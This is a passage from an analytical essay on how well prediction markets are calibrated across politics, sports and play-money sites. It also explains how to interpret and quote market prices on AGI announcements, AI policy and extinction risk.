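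Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45 at horizons of three hours or more. But beyond a month the slope is only 1.08, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi. A 70-cent political contract several months from resolution would therefore be adjusted to 71% on Polymarket and 81% on Kalshi. Given this difference, it is safer to conclude only that mid-priced political contracts should usually be adjusted away from 50%, without relying on a particular amount.

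Le found the largest distortion in politics, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias there than in most subjects, with a slope they couldn't distinguish from zero. The two studies measure different things. Bürgi and colleagues looked no more than ten days ahead and weighted every daily price equally, while Le included contracts months from resolution and gave the most weight to the most heavily traded ones.

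The two studies also cover different prices. About two-thirds of the prices in *Makers and Takers* were at or below 10 cents or at or above 90, while Le excluded prices below 5 cents or above 95. If a slope of 1.83 held at every price, the corrected probability would differ from the price by less than 2 points for a 2-cent contract and by 13 points for a 70-cent contract. A sample full of very cheap contracts can therefore show only a small bias in cents even when mid-range prices are far off. Le's figures are more relevant to a mid-priced contract on a big election.

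### Sports in the final minutes, and parlays

Sports provide much more data, because games end every day. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated between half an hour and four hours before the market closed. In the last ten minutes they were far too close to 50%, and hockey contracts at 40 cents almost never won. The calibration slopes for those minutes were 1.6 for basketball, 2.1 for baseball and 4.6 for hockey.

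Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets overpay for the other side as a kind of insurance. A simpler explanation may be that the market closes when the game ends, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. If a losing hockey team ties the score, the game goes to overtime, and trades from just before the goal no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades that do are therefore mostly from games without a comeback. A trader watching the game can't know whether there will be one, so 40 cents could have been a fair price at the time.

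The study also covers parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. If the events are independent, the fair price is the product of the separate prices, so a parlay of two 50-cent contracts should cost 25 cents. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlays on separate games with this product, using only games in the well-calibrated period. Typical parlays on two to four games matched the product, but the median price was 7% above it with eight games and 22% above it with ten.

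Parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. The data cover 15 days of games, and many parlays probably included the same popular teams, so a few upsets could have had a large effect. Still, a parlay's price may be a poor estimate of the chance that all its events happen.

### Elections and the 2026 midterms

Published accuracy rates for election markets range from 67% to 98%. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 campaign, which found that Polymarket was 67% accurate and Kalshi 78%. PredictIt, a smaller real-money exchange that tightly limits each trader's position, did better than both. Before the midterms, Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which tracks Polymarket and Kalshi, reported that they had picked 86% of winners, with a Brier score of 0.08 on the day before an election. After the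 midterms, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts had been about 98% accurate.

The share of favorites that win depends heavily on how close the races are. If prices are well calibrated, about 98 of 100 favorites priced at 98 cents will win, compared with about 60 of 100 priced at 60 cents. A high rate may only mean that the exchange listed many safe seats.

Markets correctly predicted the main result of the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) describes South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham, as a notable miss. Williams's *Prediction markets vs. polls* (2026) reports that markets also did better than late polls at predicting the winners of several key races.

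Polls are an easy benchmark to beat because a poll isn't a forecast. The New York Times compared markets with election forecasts, which turn polls and other data into probabilities. It found that markets did no better than these forecasts for most of the race, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Markets did better near Election Day, when the polls and forecasts were out of date. A market price from the summer therefore added little to a free forecast. This evidence comes from one election, in which a single national swing can make dozens of prices look accurate or inaccurate together.

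*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the 2024 national presidential race was more accurate than every model based on polls. But the race had only one outcome, so scoring prices from many days still tests them against a single result.

They also calculated what a trader would have earned by buying one contract a day on the side a rival forecast favored. On control of the House, a trader following the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar staked on Kalshi. Kalshi was also less accurate on individual House districts, where its markets ran for only six days and had little volume. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, so their finding that volume hardly matters may not apply to the markets with the least trading.

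### Does play money work as well?

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), by Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues, is the best-known early comparison of real-money and play-money markets. It followed the same 208 National Football League games on Tradesports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, so neither site had easier questions. The favorites on each site won about two-thirds of the time, and the two sites were about equally accurate. *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (2006), by Rosenbloom and Notz, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on questions outside sports. One possible reason is that fans study football without being paid, but fewer people will research an obscure economic question for free.

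A newer comparison favors play money, but it comes from an interested party. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets from Servan-Schreiber's own company, mostly on elections and geopolitics. Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119, against 0.165 for 259 Polymarket markets and 0.199 for 183 Kalshi markets. Much of Kalshi's gap came from its mix of topics. With Hypermind's mix, Polymarket would have scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151.

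This adjusts for topic, but the questions were still different. Hypermind's score also treats each outcome of a multiple-choice market as a separate Yes/No forecast, which makes low scores easier to get. On a question with six equally likely answers, a forecaster who knows nothing scores 0.14 this way, compared with 0.25 on an even Yes/No question. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three platforms are in the same range, which seems fair.

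That result doesn't apply directly to Manifold, where users can buy mana but not cash it out. Hypermind gives everyone the same starting balance and no refills, so bad forecasters lose their influence, and it has paid its best traders €72,000 in prizes over the years.

The most useful evidence on Manifold comes from matched questions. In *Calibration City*, wasabipesto describes a project that linked 931 markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket after checking that their resolution rules were essentially equivalent. Kalshi came first by only a few percent, and no platform won on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus, where people submit forecasts without betting, was best on science. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved" at how low it ranked. Matching the rules removes the biggest source of unfairness, but it doesn't show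 whether Manifold ranked lower because it uses play money or because it had fewer traders on each question.

Thin trading is probably part of it. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares questions that appeared on both sites. Metaculus forecasts tended to respond to news faster, and Manifold's prices had more short spikes. A commenter blamed most of the narrow spikes on inexperienced traders who didn't realize how far a bet would move the price. Other traders quickly corrected the price.

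Users get mana, Manifold's play money, mostly from past bets and time spent on the site, so its distribution may follow forecasting skill more closely than the distribution of dollars does, at least among users who don't buy it. When Manifold lends users mana against their open bets, a long-term bet doesn't tie up their whole stake. This should reduce the overpricing of distant longshots, but the loans also let people who are wrong keep betting for longer, which could make prices less accurate.

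When authors resolve their own questions, they can ask about things that an exchange would find too vague to list. But traders then have to guess how the author will rule, and the author may have a bet on the answer. An undergraduate who posted a question on Manifold in 2025 promised not to trade in it, which would avoid that conflict of interest.

A student planned to compare the accuracy of Polymarket, which uses real money, with that of Manifold, which uses play money. The student would pair at least 150 Polymarket and Manifold markets with identical rules, take both prices a week before resolution, and leave out markets whose outcomes were likely to depend on one another. Manifold's traders gave Polymarket a 44% chance of proving significantly more accurate.

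## Reading and quoting prices on AI timelines and AI policy

Kalshi traders were "pricing a 42% probability that OpenAI will achieve AGI" before 2030, according to Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can think as well as a person about almost anything. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing in a crypto wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, Yes pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. The price therefore reflects the chance of an announcement, which doesn't depend on OpenAI achieving AGI. Kalshi's own title makes the two easy to confuse because it uses the word "achieve".

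The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, apparently from late 2025, was more careful. It reported odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year. It also noted that Manifold, where traders thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, uses play money.

Polymarket posted on X on October 10, 2026 that there was a 6% chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) turned this into a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds". The rules in Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* don't support that, because they count the bubble as burst only if at least three events from a list happen within a set period. One is Nvidia's share price closing 50% below its record, and another is a fund of semiconductor stocks closing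 40% below its record. Nvidia could fall 45% and the fund 35% without either fall counting, but few investors would then say that the AI trade had held.

Polymarket also posted that day that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) warned investors that a pause of any length would hurt chip suppliers. Neither the post nor the article defines a pause, so a reader can't tell whether the 40% refers to stopping one training run for a week or stopping all training indefinitely.

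### An AGI announcement at 12 to 13 cents

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* opened on October 28, 2025. It resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created AGI. On May 28, 2026, the bid was 12 cents and the ask was 13 cents. Total volume was about $77,000, but only about $8 of it was traded that day.

At a fee rate of 0.04, a taker buying Yes at 13 cents paid a fee of 0.45 cents, for a total of 13.45 cents. Invested elsewhere at 4% a year, that money would have grown to 13.8 cents over seven months, so buying Yes made sense only for someone who put the chance of an announcement above 13.8%. A taker buying No paid 88 cents plus a fee of 0.42 cents, which would have grown to 90.5 cents, so buying No made sense only for someone who put the chance below 9.5%.

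So the displayed price of about 12.5% corresponds to a range of roughly 9.5% to 13.8%, assuming that Polymarket paid no holding reward on this market. Lost interest accounts for more than half of the range's width, nearly all of it on the low side. If the favorite-longshot bias affects AI contracts, it is another reason to favor the low end. With $8 of trading in a day, hardly anyone was there to correct the price if it was wrong.

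This is still only the chance of an announcement. It depends on the chance of AGI as follows, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement | no AGI).

Suppose there is a 5% chance that OpenAI has AGI by the deadline, a 60% chance that it announces AGI if it has it, and a 10% chance that it announces AGI if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 3% + 9.5% = 12.5%. If those probabilities are instead 30%, 30% and 5%, the chance of an announcement is 9% + 3.5%, which is also 12.5%. A price of 12.5% for an announcement is therefore consistent with either a 5% or a 30% chance of AGI.

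Both cases are plausible. People disagree about what AGI means, so a company that wants attention or investment can choose a definition that its latest model meets, and the rules don't require anyone else to agree. A company that does have AGI might keep quiet while it tests the system, or because it fears regulation. It might also have stopped using the term "AGI".

### Yearly chances from a series of dates

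Kalshi also lists contracts on any company announcing AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and claiming "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" technology isn't enough. The company can be private, as long as two major business news outlets have covered it. Many companies could therefore make the claim, which helps explain why these contracts cost so much more than the ones on OpenAI.

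Contracts with successive deadlines show how likely the event is in each year if it hasn't already happened. In June 2026, the price was 64 cents for an announcement before 2029 and 71 cents for one before 2030. The 7-cent difference implies a 7% chance that the first announcement comes during 2029. The prices also imply a 36% chance of no announcement before 2029, so the chance of one during 2029, if none has come earlier, is 7/36, or about 19%. The table repeats the calculation for 2030 and for the March 28 prices, which come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026).

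| | March 28, 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement before 2029 | 56¢ | 64¢ |
| Announcement before 2030 | 57¢ | 71¢ |
| Announcement before 2031 | 62¢ | 73¢ |
| Chance in 2029, if none earlier | 2% | 19% |
| Chance in 2030, if none earlier | 12% | 7% |

The drop from 19% to 7% in June could reflect a sensible belief. Suppose there is a 75% chance that companies are willing to claim AGI, in which case the chance of a first claim is 55% each year, and a 25% chance that no company will claim it for many years. This gives prices of 65, 70 and 73 cents, almost exactly the June prices. The yearly chance falls because each year without a claim makes it more likely that companies are unwilling to make one.

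But the drop could also be noise. If the middle price had been 69 cents instead of 71, the chances would have been 14% and 13%, almost no drop. The March prices showed the opposite pattern, and it is hard to think of news that would explain the change. Prices for distant dates are also harder to interpret because traders may forgo interest on their money. For a trader who earns no interest from the platform, a price of 73 cents for a date four and a half years away is consistent with any belief between 68% and 87%.

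Two of the March prices contradicted each other. An announcement before April 2028 was priced at 51% and one before July 2028 at 48%, although any announcement before April is also before July. A trader could buy No on the April contract for 49 cents and Yes on the July one for 48, paying 97 cents for a pair that returns at least $1. But Kalshi's standard fees would add 3.5 cents, raising the total cost above the guaranteed $1 even if both contracts were available at the displayed prices. Errors of a few cents can therefore last, and they matter much more for the difference between two prices than for either price alone.

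In April 2026, Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI stood at 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents before 2028 and 44 cents before 2030. These prices imply a chance of about 13% in 2027 if there is no announcement in 2026, and about 13% a year in 2028 and 2029 if there is still none. The yearly chance looks much steadier than in the series for an announcement by any company, but a price change of a couple of cents would alter it too.

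### Questions about capabilities

Manifold users can ask about AGI itself because they can resolve their own questions by judgment. *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* requires the public demonstration of a single AI system that meets several conditions, such as matching human experts in at least five fields and learning entirely new tasks with little instruction and no retraining. An announcement alone wouldn't be enough, and a system could qualify even if its developer never called it AGI.

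The Manifold price was 50%, compared with 71 cents on Kalshi for an announcement by any company over the same period. The Manifold question had about 10 traders and 291 mana of volume, so a small bet could have moved the price by several points, and 50% may be little more than the starting price. The 21-point gap is therefore not good evidence that traders saw a 21% chance of an empty announcement.

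On the other Manifold question, which The Information described as a coin flip, the halfway point was 2036. Differences in definitions and trading dates, along with the small number of traders, could explain some of the six-year gap. Someone could quote one question to argue that "Manifold expects AGI soon" and the other to argue that it doesn't.

### Three contracts on AI policy

In American law, preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) stood at 24% in March 2026, with apparently 13 traders. A law counts even if it preempts only some kinds of AI regulation or merely penalizes states for regulating AI. An executive order doesn't count, and neither does the general principle that federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

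Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* listed Kalshi's contract at 32% in the same month. Despite the title, most conceivable AI laws wouldn't qualify. The law must restrict products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by forbidding their creation, limiting how companies train them, preventing certain uses, or restricting trade in them with other countries. The contract would resolve No if a law only required companies to publish safety reports. It could resolve Yes if a law banned exporting AI software to one country, though few people would call that "AI regulation" in an argument about safety.

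Two proposals from 2026 show how much the contracts' requirements differ. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If either became law in time, the Manifold question should resolve Yes. Preemption alone would not satisfy the Kalshi contract. The Senate draft might, but traders would have to guess whether a power to block models counts as forbidding their creation or preventing their use. Both contracts have deadlines in the first days of January 2027.

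Polymarket's contracts on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had much shorter horizons. After a US government directive in June 2026, traders bet on when US customers would get the model back. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), a restoration would count even if some customers were still denied access because of their nationality. A headline saying the model was "back for Americans" might therefore have been too strong, even if the contract resolved Yes.

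The June 17 contract resolved No, according to the price-tracking site Orrery. On June 24, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) put the next deadline at 41%. Orrery listed the July 3 contract at 99 cents on July 1, up about 75 cents from the day before. Both "24%" and "99%" would have been accurate quotations of that contract, one day apart, and the jump doesn't mean that 24 cents was a bad price.

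### Extinction, and money after AGI

No ordinary contract can provide the market price for human extinction risk that some people in AI debates want. Suppose an exchange listed a contract on extinction within three years. Yes would be worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. No would pay $1 if humanity survived, and its holder would have no use for money otherwise. Every other investment is also useless to its holder after extinction, so the probability of extinction doesn't affect how No compares with them.

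The only remaining consideration is interest. Buying No at 1 − p earns more than investing the money elsewhere at 4% only if p is above 11.1 cents, the same limit as for an impossible event. Below that, the price could settle anywhere, depending on who wanted to make a point or hoped to resell. This is true whether traders put the risk at 0.1% or at 50%, so a price of 1 cent or 8 cents would be no evidence of whether people are safe.

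One alternative is to trade on smaller disasters, such as an AI accident that kills a million people. Survivors could collect on that contract, but converting its price into a probability of extinction requires a further estimate that the market doesn't provide. Play money doesn't solve the problem, since nobody would survive extinction to benefit from the mana or reputation they had earned by predicting it.

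A better way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist first. Suppose a borrower receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years if people are still around. At 4% interest, the $100 would grow to $148, so the borrower expects to profit only if they put the chance of survival below 74%. This gives a pessimist a reason to trade, but the terms don't isolate the risk of extinction, because the lender also has to worry about ordinary default and the borrower may simply need cash.

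AGI contracts have a milder version of this problem. If advanced AI made everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter less, so people would pay less for a contract that pays out in that case. He and Treich's formula for traders with a shared stake gives a price of about 18 cents if all traders put the chance of AGI at 30% and expect it to double their wealth.

The effect can also go the other way. If the same traders expect AGI to take their jobs and halve their wealth, Yes works as insurance and the price is 46 cents. Savings might also become more valuable if people could no longer earn much by working. The problem is smaller for an announcement contract that ends within months, since a press release doesn't change anyone's wealth by much, but it is a serious objection to reading prices on AGI in the 2030s as probabilities.

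Traders who expect rapid progress may also have better uses for their money. For example, a trader might be certain in mid-2026 that a company will announce AGI in mid-2030, and expect AI shares to return 15% a year until then. Buying Yes at 73 cents would bring in about $1.11, including Kalshi's interest, while the same 73 cents in shares would grow to $1.28. This trader might never buy the contract, despite being certain that it will pay. The most optimistic people therefore have the least reason to correct a price that is too low, although a cautious trader might still prefer the contract because shares are riskier.

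### Lab insiders and the missing track record

Employees of an AI company may know what it will announce next month, but they probably have much less of an advantage in predicting what will happen in 2029. If they or people they talk to trade, prices on imminent releases and announcements should be more informative than prices on distant ones. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model totaled nearly $10 million and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Kalshi bars anyone with such information from trading its contract on any company announcing AGI.

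It is hard to establish how much insiders affect prices. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 14% of longshot bets on Polymarket won, compared with 25% of those in political markets. It defined longshots as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. ACDC considers markets riskiest when one person or a small group decides the outcome, and an announcement by an AI company fits that description. But if the average price of the political longshots was 25 cents, you would expect 25% of them to win even without insiders. The difference is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that insiders placed the winning bets.

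Insiders also need someone to trade against. In a market with $8 of trading in a day, a large order would move the price sharply and attract attention. A flat price in the OpenAI contract is therefore weak evidence that the company has nothing planned.

A track record for AI contracts would settle some of this, but the large calibration studies by Le and by Bürgi and colleagues don't treat AI as a separate category. A reader therefore has to use a correction from politics or finance, or make none. The Fable contracts were about access to an existing model, and they provide almost no evidence about calibration because their few outcomes all depended on the same decision.

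### What to include in a quotation

A fair quotation includes the platform, the exact question, the date of the price, the bid and ask, the money at stake, the horizon, and whether the money is real. The exact question is the rule that decides payment, since Kalshi's titles alone would mislead a reader about both AGI and AI regulation. Open interest, the amount still held in unsettled contracts, is a better measure of the money at stake than volume. A writer who has only the volume should label it as volume.

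A report on the OpenAI contract could read: "On May 28, 2026, traders on Polymarket, a real-money exchange, were bidding 12 cents and asking 13 for a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces by December 31 that it has created AGI. Volume was about $77,000 in total and $8 that day." A journalist with less space could write that Polymarket's thinly traded contract implied a roughly 10% to 14% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year.
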